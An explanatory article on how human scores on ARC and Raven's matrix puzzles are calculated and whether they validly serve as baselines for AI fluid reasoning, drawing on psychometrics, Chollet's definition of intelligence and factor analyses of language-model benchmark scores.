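# Human performance on ARC and Raven puzzles as a baseline for AI fluid reasoning

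## What the puzzles are and what a human baseline is

Raven's Progressive Matrices and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) are two families of visual puzzles in which the test taker works out an unstated rule from a few examples and applies it. The British psychologist John C. Raven developed the matrices in the 1930s to study human intelligence, and they have become one of the most common intelligence tests. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first ARC puzzles in 2019 to test machines, but designed them so that people could take the test too. Neither family requires language or factual knowledge, so researchers treat both as tests of fluid reasoning, the ability to solve new problems without relying on stored knowledge.

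Reports of an AI system's score on these puzzles usually put a human score beside it, and readers use the comparison to judge whether the machine has reached human level. The reliability of that judgment depends on how the human score was calculated. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC tests, announced that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had surpassed the human baseline on the newest of them, a set of small games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, but that median covers only players who completed the level. For the preceding version of the test, the foundation used a human figure of 100% because, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), at least two people had solved each puzzle, so neither figure is the score of an average person.

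### Matrix problems and Raven's tests

A matrix problem is a grid of figures with one missing. Here is a small one, with the figures put into words:

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| circle, 1 dot | square, 2 dots | triangle, 3 dots |
| square, 1 dot | triangle, 2 dots | circle, 3 dots |
| triangle, 1 dot | circle, 2 dots | ? |

In the top and middle rows, the number of dots goes up by one from each figure to the next, so the missing figure should have three dots. Each complete row also has one circle, one square and one triangle, and the bottom row lacks a square. The answer is therefore a square with three dots, which the solver looks for among the options printed below the grid. A careful test writer will have included wrong options that obey one rule and break the other, such as a square with two dots.

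Raven devised the test with the geneticist Lionel Penrose for research on the inherited and environmental sources of ability, and published it in 1938. The Standard Progressive Matrices have 60 problems in five sets of 12, and the problems get harder within each set. Each problem has six to eight answer options. The Advanced Progressive Matrices, for adolescents and adults of above-average ability, have a first set of 12 problems and a second of 36. A coloured version is for young children and the elderly. Testers give the matrices with or without a time limit. From 1942, every entrant to the British armed forces took a 20-minute version. A timed score reflects speed as well as reasoning, so it is not interchangeable with an untimed one.

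The number of correct answers means little on its own, so testers compare it with norms, the spread of scores in a large reference sample, usually of the same age. They can then report that a person did better than, say, 75% of that group. Norms go out of date. In the 1980s the political scientist James Flynn used decades of Raven scores from military conscripts to show that average scores had risen from one generation to the next, so the same raw score ranks lower against newer norms than against older ones. In 1998 the publisher issued parallel forms, with new problems matched in difficulty to the old, because too many people knew the originals.

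### ARC puzzles

A static ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. In each pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The test taker gets one more input grid and has to draw its output. For example, suppose the grids are four cells by four and mostly black. In the first pair, the input has a grey line along the bottom row and a red cell in the top row, and in the output the red cell rests on the line. In the second pair, a blue cell and a green cell both drop onto a grey line at the bottom. Both pairs fit the rule that coloured cells fall, but in the third the grey line runs down the left edge and a red cell slides sideways until it touches the line. The solver needs a more general rule, that coloured cells move toward the grey line and stop on contact. The test grid has a grey line along the top, with a yellow cell and a red cell in different columns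 below it. Both should move straight up into the second row.

The solver has to build this answer from scratch, including choosing the size of the grid, and a single wrong cell fails the puzzle. A blind guess succeeds one time in eight on a matrix problem with eight options, but almost never on an ARC puzzle, because there are 10<sup>16</sup> ways to fill even a four-by-four grid with ten colours.

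Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) introduced this format, which he openly modelled on Raven's matrices. The first set, now called ARC-AGI-1, had 1,000 puzzles with grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Most of the puzzles involve a single transformation. Chollet held back part of the set so that nobody could prepare a program for those puzzles. The original rules allowed three tries at each test grid, but ARC Prize now allows two.

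ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same grids and more demanding rules. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes one puzzle in which the solver must crop the picture to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects and fit each into the hole that matches its shape.

ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, replaces single-answer puzzles with 135 games, each with several levels and no instructions. The player presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell, watches what changes, and has to work out both the rules and the goal.

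Even the sliding-cells puzzle requires the notion of an object. Chollet therefore listed the knowledge that ARC takes for granted and kept the list short. He drew it from research on core knowledge, the basic notions that all humans share and that children acquire very early, typically before the age of four according to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024). His core knowledge priors include the notion that objects hang together, persist behind other objects and affect each other by contact. They also include goals, counting up to about ten, and elementary geometry such as symmetry, rotation and the difference between inside and outside. For the games, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) adds simple physics such as gravity and bouncing, and it rules out letters, digits and conventions like green for "go". Chollet conceded in 2019 that the nature of innate human knowledge is an open question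 and that ARC might not capture it correctly. If it does not, a puzzle could favour people, or some people, for reasons unrelated to reasoning.

### Fluid ability, crystallized ability and g

The idea of fluid reasoning comes from the psychologist Raymond Cattell, who in 1943 divided adult mental capacity into fluid and crystallized ability. He defined fluid ability as a general ability to "discriminate and perceive relations between any fundaments, new or old" (quoted in Brown, 2016, *Hebb and Cattell*), where fundaments are the things a person is comparing. Crystallized ability consists of "discriminatory habits long established in a particular field", which take fluid ability to form but can then be used without fresh insight. Cattell held that fluid ability rises until adolescence and then slowly declines, so adults do their best work with what they have already learned. Brown argues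 from Cattell and Donald Hebb's letters that Cattell took much of this from Hebb, who had been testing patients after brain surgery, and gave it new names. The definitions have hardly changed since. *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition* describes fluid intelligence as the use of deliberate procedures on novel problems that earlier knowledge cannot resolve.

Cattell's student John Horn, who developed the theory further, illustrated it with a riddle. A hospital has 100 patients. Some of them, an even number, have one leg and wear one shoe, and half of the others go barefoot. How many shoes are being worn? An adult who knows algebra may write *x* for the number of one-legged patients. They wear *x* shoes, and half of the remaining 100 − *x* patients wear two each, which adds 100 − *x* shoes for a total of 100. A child who has never learned algebra may instead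 notice that the shoes must average one per person. Both get the same answer, but the child has used fluid ability and the adult mostly crystallized ability.

Whether a puzzle tests fluid reasoning depends partly on what the solver already knows. A matrix problem that is new to one person may be routine for someone who has practised on a hundred like it, and a scorer cannot tell the two apart from their answers.

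Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look nothing alike. He summarized the pattern in a single statistical factor, called the general factor or *g*. Louis Thurstone rejected it and proposed seven separate abilities, as *The Relationship of Need for Cognition and Typical Intellectual Engagement with Intelligence* recounts. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which many psychologists now use, keeps both ideas by placing *g* above several broad abilities, including fluid and crystallized ability. Raven built his matrices to measure one component of Spearman's *g*, the capacity to make sense of complexity. But *g* summarizes how scores vary together across many people and tests, so nobody can measure it from a single puzzle.

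### Kinds of human baseline

A human baseline is the human figure that an AI score has to match. The same set of results can supply several. In this invented example, five people each try the same five puzzles:

| | Puzzle 1 | Puzzle 2 | Puzzle 3 | Puzzle 4 | Puzzle 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | solved | solved | solved | solved | – | 80% |
| Ben | solved | solved | – | – | solved | 60% |
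| Cho | solved | – | solved | – | – | 40% |
| Dev | solved | – | – | solved | – | 40% |
| Eve | – | – | – | – | solved | 20% |

The average score is 48%, or 12 successes in 25 attempts. The median is 40%, and the best performer, Ana, scored 80%. At least two people solved each puzzle, so by that standard the group's figure is 100%, although nobody solved all five. An AI system that solves three of the five puzzles scores 60%, which is 12 points above the average, 20 points below Ana, and 40 points below the 100% in "humans can solve 100%".

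A test's solvability is the percentage of its puzzles that at least a set number of people solved. Designers use it to confirm that the puzzles are possible. It works poorly as a score to beat because the designers fix it in advance. ARC Prize, for example, drops any candidate puzzle that fewer than two people solve. If Ana had not taken the test, only one person would have solved puzzles 2, 3 and 4. The designers would have dropped those three, and solvability on the remaining two would still be 100%.

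The LessWrong post *ARC AGI 2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that ARC Prize's leaderboard listed human scores of 98% for ARC-AGI-1 and 100% for ARC-AGI-2, which made the newer test look slightly easier for people. The 98% was one person's score on the private puzzles, while the 100% was the share of puzzles that passed the two-person bar. The post estimates the average human score on ARC-AGI-2 at about 53% or lower. It also notes that a puzzle can pass the bar by luck. If only one person in nine can solve it and nine people try, two or more will succeed about a quarter of the time. The bar was lower for puzzles with more than one test grid, because Chollet and colleagues accepted a puzzle if two people had each solved at least one of its grids.

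In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a method closer to the way Raven's testers use norms. They would give the tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and report the percentage of them the AI system outperforms. Reaching the 99th percentile would then be a much larger claim than passing the median. They mention the sample's best score as a stronger bar, but warn that it is hard to put a margin of error on a maximum. In the table, for example, removing Ana lowers the best score from 80% to 60%.

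ARC Prize counts actions in its games, so it also has to choose which player's count to use as the baseline. Suppose ten people try one level. Five finish, in 20, 24, 40, 60 and 90 actions, and five give up. Until April 2026, ARC Prize would have used the second-best player's count, 24. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records the switch to the median finisher, here 40. With an even number of finishers, ARC Prize uses the slower of the middle two, such as the third fastest of four. Luck was one reason for the change. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* mentions a level where a blind early choice could rule out the shortest route, however well a person played afterwards.

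An AI system that needs 36 actions for this level uses 10% fewer than the present baseline but 50% more than the old one. Under the old baseline it would earn only 44% of the credit, because the foundation squares the ratio of human to AI actions. Neither baseline includes the five people, half the group, who gave up without completing the level.

*ARC-AGI-3* also reports the "best first-run playthrough", which combines the fewest actions anyone used on each level. If one player needs 10 actions for the first level and 50 for the second, and another needs 30 and 15, the combined run takes 25 actions, while the faster player takes 45.

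## What would make human scores a valid yardstick for AI

Suppose a person and an AI system each solve 60% of a set of ARC puzzles. Concluding that the system reasons as well as the person takes an argument in three steps:

1. The person's score reflects their fluid reasoning.
2. The same score from an AI system reflects the same ability.
3. It therefore makes sense to compare the two scores as measurements of that ability.

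Studies of people can support the first step, but the second needs evidence from AI systems. The third also requires the person and the system to take the test under similar conditions, such as the same number of tries. Fair conditions and an accurate count are enough to support the more modest claim that the system solves as many of these puzzles as the person.

### From a score to an ability

A test has construct validity to the degree that its scores reflect the ability its designers want to measure. Nobody can observe fluid reasoning directly and check the scores against it. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) proposed an indirect check, in which researchers use a theory of the ability to predict how test scores should relate to other things, then test those predictions. They called the web of predicted relations a nomological network.

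They illustrated it with an imaginary test X that may measure proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense each person is. Anxiety is a better interpretation of the scores than academic ambition, because a measure of ambition should also correlate with social class and career plans, and X hardly does. By the same logic, if Raven's matrices measure fluid reasoning, people with high scores should do well on other unfamiliar problems and have less of an advantage on a spelling test. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which applies these ideas to language models, sets the strict requirement that scores correlate with tests of similar abilities and only with those. Almost all mental tests correlate to some extent, which is why Spearman proposed *g*, so in practice researchers have to compare how strong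 the correlations are.

Coaching pupils is another way to check a test's validity. Cronbach and Meehl count a test as a valid measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves both scores and schoolwork, but consider its validity poor if only the scores improve.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that validity depends on causation, not correlation. On this account, a test is valid if the ability it is meant to measure exists and differences in that ability cause differences in the scores. Among schoolchildren, for example, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age. But reading ability does not affect shoe size, so shoe size is not a valid test of reading, however high the correlation.

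Psychologists have studied the validity of Raven's matrices for decades. ARC started without such research. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet listed as one of ARC's weaknesses that its validity "is not established" and called for large studies of people to investigate it. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that many language-model benchmarks also lack evidence of construct validity, citing a review of 445 of them.

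### From people to machines

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a score on a human test has its usual meaning only for the population in which researchers validated the test. They compare giving such a test to an AI system to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number but the robot has no pulse. They conclude that researchers should stop giving AI systems human tests and develop new ones for them.

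The property that would let a test cross from people to machines is measurement invariance. Test takers with the same ability must have the same chance of each result, whichever group they belong to. In this invented example, the people and the AI systems have equal totals:

| | Counting puzzles | Rotation puzzles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| AI systems | 100% | 10% | 55% |

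If both groups had the same level of a single ability and the test were invariant, they would do equally well on each kind of puzzle. They do not, so their shared average of 55% does not show that they are equally able.

Statisticians usually write the result on puzzle *i* as *X*<sub>i</sub> = *α*<sub>i</sub> + *λ*<sub>i</sub>*ξ* + *ε*<sub>i</sub>. Here *ξ* is the ability, *λ*<sub>i</sub> is how strongly the puzzle depends on it, *α*<sub>i</sub> is how easy the puzzle is regardless of ability, and *ε*<sub>i</sub> is everything else, including luck. They estimate *α* and *λ* separately in each group and see whether they match. If *λ* matches and *α* does not, the puzzle depends on the ability equally in both groups but is easier for one group at the same level of ability. These estimates require many test takers, so one model's score is not enough, and a collection of different models is needed.

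The clearest failures so far come from personality questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which three language models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. Their answers also did not group into the five traits that the questionnaire measures in people. These results are only weak evidence about matrix problems, because describing oneself is very different from completing a grid. The relevant evidence for matrix problems is how scores on reasoning tests vary together across models.

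Cronbach and Meehl's paper also offers a counterargument. Physicists measure the temperature of the sun and the temperature of a gas in a laboratory by entirely different methods, but they can call both temperature because a single theory of heat covers both. The second step of the argument could therefore succeed even if people and machines solved puzzles differently, but it would need a theory of reasoning that covers both, and no such theory is as well supported as the theory of heat.

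Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, suggests starting with an existing network, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities, then testing which of its relations hold in language models and revising it where they do not. He prefers this to Borsboom's causal account because researchers who look inside models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, and nothing that clearly corresponds to reasoning. A model can also take far more tests than a person would sit through, which makes its network of relations easier to map.

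### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet also objected to judging a program's learning ability by its skill, as we do with people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so we can infer that a person who plays it well is good at learning. A chess program may owe its strength to its programmers or to an enormous number of practice games. Chollet's example was OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players of the video game Dota 2. Within days of its public release, ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably.

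He therefore defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much skill a system gets out of what it already knows and what it is shown. In slightly simplified notation, his formula is:

*I* = average over tasks of [ *ω* · *θ* · Σ<sub>C</sub> *p*<sub>C</sub> · *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ]

The weight *ω* is the value placed on a task, and *θ* is the level of skill that counts as solving it. *C* is a possible course of training, and *p*<sub>C</sub> is its probability. The sum includes only courses that bring the system to that level, so a system that learns a task only some of the time scores lower.

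The other three terms use algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Let *S* be the shortest program that solves the task. Each term is a quantity of information divided by the length of *S*:

- **Generalization difficulty (*GD*)** is how much of *S* is still missing from the simplest program that fits the training examples, after allowing for what the system contained at the start. In the sliding-cells puzzle, "coloured cells fall" fits the first two pairs but not the third, so part of the solution is missing.
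- **Priors (*P*)** are how much of *S* the system contains before training. Unrelated knowledge hardly counts.
- **Experience (*E*)** is the relevant information that the system receives during training and does not yet have, added up over every step.

Two invented systems, A and B, both end up solving every test grid of a task. The solution is 100 bits long, and each system starts with 20 of them, so *P* is 0.2 for both. For both systems, *GD* is 0.5, and the value, skill and probability are 1. System A gets the missing 80 bits from ten examples, so its *E* is 0.8. System B retains so little of each example that it needs a hundred. Information it didn't retain counts as new when it appears again, so by the end B has received 480 bits and its *E* is 4.8.

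| | Accuracy | *GD* | *P* | *E* | *GD* / (*P* + *E*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 100% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| System B | 100% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 0.1 |

The two are equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition A is five times as intelligent on this task. A third system with the whole solution built in would also be 100% accurate, but its intelligence score would be zero because it has nothing left to generalize.

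Nobody can calculate these numbers for a person or a language model. There is no general method for finding the shortest program, and Chollet considered it impractical to measure prior knowledge in full. He recommended comparing only systems with similar priors, on tasks both can learn, at a skill level both can reach. He wrote that "comparing maximum realized skill does not constitute an intelligence comparison." Under his approach, the more intelligent system is the one that needs less experience to reach the shared skill level.

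By that standard, comparing human and AI percentages on an ARC leaderboard is not enough. The static puzzles limit how many examples a system gets for each puzzle, but the score doesn't account for what the system learned beforehand. Counting actions in the games comes closer to measuring experience, but *ARC-AGI-3* leaves out a model's internal reasoning and earlier training.

Chollet presented the definition as one useful option among several. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but still treats efficient learning as a sign of intelligence.

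### The case for comparing AI with people

If puzzles are new to the solver, the easiest explanation of a high score, that someone has already worked out the answers, is ruled out. In the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote a program called ANALOGY that solved geometric problems like those in intelligence tests. Chollet argued that in such cases the programmer has solved the problems and the program only stores the solution. ARC is therefore meant to use puzzles that neither the system nor its developers have seen. It also gives only a few examples of each rule, which makes it harder to succeed just by using a lot of data.

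ARC Prize's designers use a rule of thumb to judge whether games are novel. If one program could solve two games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined, the games are probably too similar.

Shared priors are meant to make the comparison fair. A puzzle about objects and symmetry should need only what every person already knows, whereas a vocabulary test would favour whoever has read more. People are also the only proven example of fluid reasoning. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) argue in *ARC Prize 2025* that AI reasoning works where training has covered the relevant knowledge, and that human reasoning does not depend on knowledge in that way. If they are right, human performance on unfamiliar problems is a natural target for AI.

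The AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues have proposed a broader approach called universal psychometrics, which extends psychological measurement to any intelligent system, including animals and machines. Chollet disagreed, arguing that ability can be measured only over a chosen range of tasks. For example, people are very good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the crude rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. A test of longest-route problems would therefore rank people below a trivial program. Chollet concluded that human tasks are the only range we can meaningfully assess at present. This is a good reason to use people as the reference for *human-like* intelligence, but a test limited to human tasks will not measure abilities that people lack.

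### Objections and replies

Psychologists validated the matrices by studying why some people score higher than others. These studies reveal little about what all test takers have in common, because shared traits cannot explain differences in scores. For example, nearly everyone who sits a Raven test can see that a tilted square is still a square, but an AI model might fail a problem because it cannot. Its low score would then have a cause that rarely lowers a person's score. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden go further and argue that a statistical model of differences among people does not describe what happens inside any one of them.

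Freiesleben replies that human theory gives researchers a place to start and keeps "reasoning" close to its everyday meaning. That justifies using the tests in AI research, but not yet treating a model's matrix score as a measure of its fluid reasoning, because by his own account the relations in that theory still have to be tested in models.

People and models also bring different knowledge to the test. ARC's list of priors only partly solves this problem, because it specifies what a solver needs but doesn't prevent anyone from using more. A language model may have trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles, while a person may have spent years playing video games. Chollet wrote in 2019 that systems with more extensive priors should not take the test and that those with fewer are at a disadvantage. Private puzzles help enforce that exclusion, as long as they differ enough from the public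 ones.

Another difficulty is that a test records performance (what the test taker does), while the question is about competence (what the test taker can do). In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) borrows this distinction from linguistics and child psychology. For example, babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support. They apparently expect things to fall but have poor control of their hands.

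Firestone proposes three ways to make a comparison fairer: put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each a suitable version of the task. In one experiment, he and a colleague used images that look like meaningless patterns to people but that a neural network confidently labels as, for example, a crossword puzzle. The network had to choose from a fixed list of labels, and when people had to choose from such labels too, they picked the network's label more often than chance. For ARC, the equivalent would be to show people the grids as rows of digits, which is how language models often receive them, or to give the models pictures.

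Some gaps between people and machines remain under fair conditions, so the distinction between performance and competence cannot explain every machine failure. Firestone discusses nine image-recognition networks that could learn to judge whether two shapes were touching but performed at or near chance when judging whether they were the same. People find the second task trivial, and they had the same two answers to choose from as the networks, so he took the difference to be a deep one. The networks date from the 2010s, and the finding does not carry over to current models.

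*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the same distinction to language models. The human baseline also needs scrutiny. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" for judging machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Readers can easily make this mistake with the human figure of 100% for ARC-AGI-2, which is not an average person's score.

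High scores can mislead too. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has argued that when a person answers a question correctly, we can usually expect them to manage a slight variation on it, but that we cannot safely expect the same of AI systems, which may have used a shortcut. Researchers can make a high score more convincing by testing the same concept in many variations, as Mitchell recommends, and by asking for the rule along with the answer.

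Choosing puzzles that people can solve can also create a gap between human and AI scores by itself. Chollet and colleagues describe ARC puzzles as hard for AI systems yet easy for people, and ARC Prize keeps only those that enough people have solved. It sends games that fail this test back to their developers, who watch recordings to see where players got stuck. Suppose people and an AI system each solve 50 of 100 candidate puzzles, with 25 in common. Both score 50% on the full set, but if the designers keep only the 50 that people solved, people score 100% and the AI system scores 50%.

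ARC Prize says it aims to measure the "residual gap" between AI and human-level general intelligence. The selection of puzzles makes sense for that purpose, because if ordinary people can solve a puzzle without training and an AI system cannot, the system lacks something, whether or not the puzzle is typical. But the measured gap depends on which puzzles the designers kept, so a score of 50% does not mean that a system is halfway to human ability.

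The same selection makes an AI success more impressive, other things being equal. GPT-6 Astra passed the human baseline on games whose levels designers had adjusted until enough people could finish them, and nobody had adjusted them to suit the model. Prior training on similar games could offset that disadvantage, so the model's preparation matters as much as its score.

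## What scores go together with, in people and across AI systems

Psychologists have plenty of evidence on how people's Raven scores correlate with their other abilities. Cronbach and Meehl proposed using such correlations as an indirect check on a test's validity. There is almost no comparable evidence for people's ARC scores. There are many correlations for AI models, but they are hard to interpret.

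Squaring the correlation between two measures gives the share of variance they have in common, so a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to 25%. A test's loading on a factor such as *g* can be read as its correlation with that factor and squared in much the same way.

### Raven scores and *g*

Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, report that people's scores on a wide range of mental tests correlate at 0.45 to 0.50 on average. The general factor, *g*, typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in those scores, and tests of fluid reasoning are most closely related to it. Chuderski (2022), in *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations*, cites studies in which the loading of fluid ability on *g* reaches 1, making the two statistically indistinguishable, at least when the people tested are fairly similar to each other.

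That result is for a factor based on several tests, and Raven's is only one test. Gignac argued in 2015 that Raven's is not a uniquely pure measure of *g*. If a matrix test has a loading of 0.7 on *g*, then *g* accounts for 49% of the variance in its scores, and the other 51% comes from elsewhere, including luck. One likely source is visual processing, which the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model treats as a separate broad ability. Chuderski points out that most tests of inductive reasoning use figures and most tests of deductive reasoning use words, so it is hard to separate the type of reasoning from the type of material. A good reasoner who has trouble telling overlapping shapes apart will get a misleadingly low Raven's score.

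### Working memory, school and work

Working memory is the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. It predicts fluid reasoning better than the other simple mental capacities psychologists have compared with it, but they disagree about how strongly. In *Working Memory and Intelligence*, Ackerman, Beier and Boyle (2005) examined the claim that working memory and general intelligence are nearly the same. They pooled correlations between individual tests and concluded that the two share less than 25% of their variance. A reply with almost the same title, *Working Memory and Intelligence* (2005), called this an underestimate caused by flaws in the method. Another reply that year reanalysed 14 data sets from more than 3,100 young adults and found a median correlation of 0.72 between working memory and reasoning, which means they share about half their variance.

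Much of the gap arises because some correlations are between single tests and others are between factors. Suppose the two factors correlate at 0.72 and each test has a loading of 0.7 on its own factor. A matrix test and a memory task would then correlate at 0.7 × 0.72 × 0.7, or about 0.35. Correlations between real tests can be even lower, as in a 2002 study by Ackerman and colleagues, where the matrices correlated at 0.24 with a memory task that involved arithmetic.

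But factors can also make the link look too strong. Chuderski describes a study in which the correlation between the two factors fell from 0.94 to 0.74 once the researchers accounted for motivation, anxiety, openness to experience and age. Time limits matter even more. When researchers varied the time allowed for two intelligence tests, the tests shared 100% of their variance with working memory under a strict limit and 36% with virtually unlimited time. People in a hurry seldom reach the last and hardest problems, which require the most advanced reasoning. A human baseline from a strictly timed matrix test therefore partly measures working memory.

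*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) describes *g* as a strong predictor of job performance, educational attainment and health. Researchers estimate *g* from many tests, and a single Raven score will usually predict less. For example, if Raven scores correlate at 0.7 with *g*, *g* correlates at 0.5 with school grades, and Raven scores are related to grades only through *g*, then Raven scores will correlate with grades at 0.35. They would explain about 12% of the variance in grades, which is useful for comparing large groups but leaves a lot of room for error about any one pupil.

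### The missing evidence for ARC

Chollet wrote in 2019 that ARC can "measure a humanlike form of general fluid intelligence" (quoted in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, 2025). *ARC-AGI-3* likewise describes the first ARC set as a test of fluid intelligence. No published study appears to have checked this by giving the same people ARC puzzles and an established test of fluid reasoning.

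The closest data come from *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (Ahn, Do and colleagues, 2026), in which 260 people received up to 75 ARC puzzles each but no standard reasoning test. In the online sample of 220, accuracy ranged from 14% to 100%. These differences may reflect fluid reasoning, but they may also reflect visual processing, practice with similar puzzles, or willingness to spend two hours on the puzzles for a bonus of 10 to 20 cents per correct answer.

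Ahn and colleagues found that puzzles with more complex rules were harder, while larger grids and extra colours made no significant difference. They took this as a sign that the puzzles test how well people work out rules. But knowing why some puzzles are harder does not explain why some people score higher. On a test of long multiplication, for example, longer numbers make the problems harder, yet pupils' scores may differ mainly because some never learned their times tables.

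ARC's resemblance to Raven's is not enough to fill the gap, since the two also differ in ways that could matter. For example, almost every ARC puzzle has a new kind of rule, and research on people gives some reason to doubt that this makes ARC a purer test of fluid reasoning. Chuderski describes an experiment in which people took three fluid reasoning tests, either one after another or with all the problems mixed together. Mixing them made it harder to get used to each test's rules. If discovering rules were central to fluid reasoning, the mixed version should have measured *g* better, but the tests loaded more highly on *g* when people took them one at a time. Constant novelty still makes it harder for a machine to rely on stored answers.

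*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that ARC and Raven's both test a form of abstraction closer to perception than to the conceptual abstraction of science and mathematics. On this view, doing well on the puzzles is some sign of intelligence but not of high-level abstraction in general.

A study could test these possibilities by giving people ARC puzzles along with tests of Raven's matrices, number series, mental rotation and vocabulary. If ARC measures fluid reasoning, it should correlate well with number series, which involve no shapes, and less well with vocabulary. A correlation mainly with mental rotation would suggest that ARC is largely a visual test. The sample would have to be fairly large, because with 40 people an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.7. With 220 people, the interval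 narrows to about 0.4 to 0.6.

Without such a study, there is much weaker evidence for ARC than for Raven's that a person's score reflects their fluid reasoning, which is the first step in the argument from scores to ability.

### Common factors among AI models

Researchers can run the same kind of analysis on AI systems by treating each model as a test taker and each benchmark as a test. An early example, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors, labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, accounted for 82% of the variance. Two pattern-matching tasks meant to test fluid reasoning loaded on the reasoning factor, but so did school mathematics and a test of resistance to common misconceptions. The statistical model fitted the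 data poorly, as the researchers expected with so few language models, although a second method better suited to small samples also produced three factors.

Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample of 591 models, which they got by removing near-duplicates from the 3,862 on a public leaderboard in March 2024. Scores on their 12 tests correlated at 0.73 on average, well above the human figure, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. They had also expected to find four narrower abilities, including fluid reasoning, but a statistical model with those four factors produced impossible values. They found only one narrower factor, a mixture of knowledge and reading.

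Ilić and Gignac classed HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible way to continue a description, as a measure of fluid reasoning. It correlated at 0.95 with a reading test but at only 0.45 with a set of quantitative problems that they had also classed as fluid reasoning. This casts doubt on construct validity, since either at least one of the two tests does not measure fluid reasoning or the human category does not apply to these models. Measurement invariance is also in doubt, because tests that measure the same ability in people may not do so in AI systems.

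Later analyses have mostly found one large factor. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) calls the main component in 77 models' scores "general capability". In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on 10 benchmarks. Krakauer's figure was 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding.

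Krakauer also reports that the general factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, its share of the variance fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released after September 2024, when models trained for step-by-step reasoning arrived. But the later group has only four models, which can differ from each other in at most three independent ways. The largest component would therefore account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random. The drop is mainly a reason to collect more data.

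### Size, data and release date

A common factor among people is interesting because nobody designed them to do well on every test. Companies do design AI models that way, and each new generation is usually better at most things than the one before. This can make two skills look connected when they are not. Here are six invented models:

| Model | Released | Grid puzzles | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
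| A | 2023 | 10% | 30% |
| B | 2023 | 20% | 20% |
| C | 2023 | 30% | 10% |
| D | 2026 | 70% | 90% |
| E | 2026 | 80% | 80% |
| F | 2026 | 90% | 70% |

Within each year, models that are better at puzzles are worse at coding, with a correlation of −1. Across all six models, the correlation is 0.86. This overall correlation is high because developers improved both skills between 2023 and 2026, so it isn't evidence that one skill helps with the other.

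Size has a similar effect. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with a model's number of parameters, the values it learns in training. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the average correlation between 19 tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after subtracting the score that each model's size would predict. Size therefore explains some of the agreement between tasks, but most of it remains.

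Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a proxy for size. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. In Kearns's preferred model, which includes size and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. But a version with the curve and without size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so the dominant factor seems to have disappeared because of the curve rather than the adjustment for size. The number of "abilities" a study finds can therefore depend on how it treats scores near the top and bottom of the scale.

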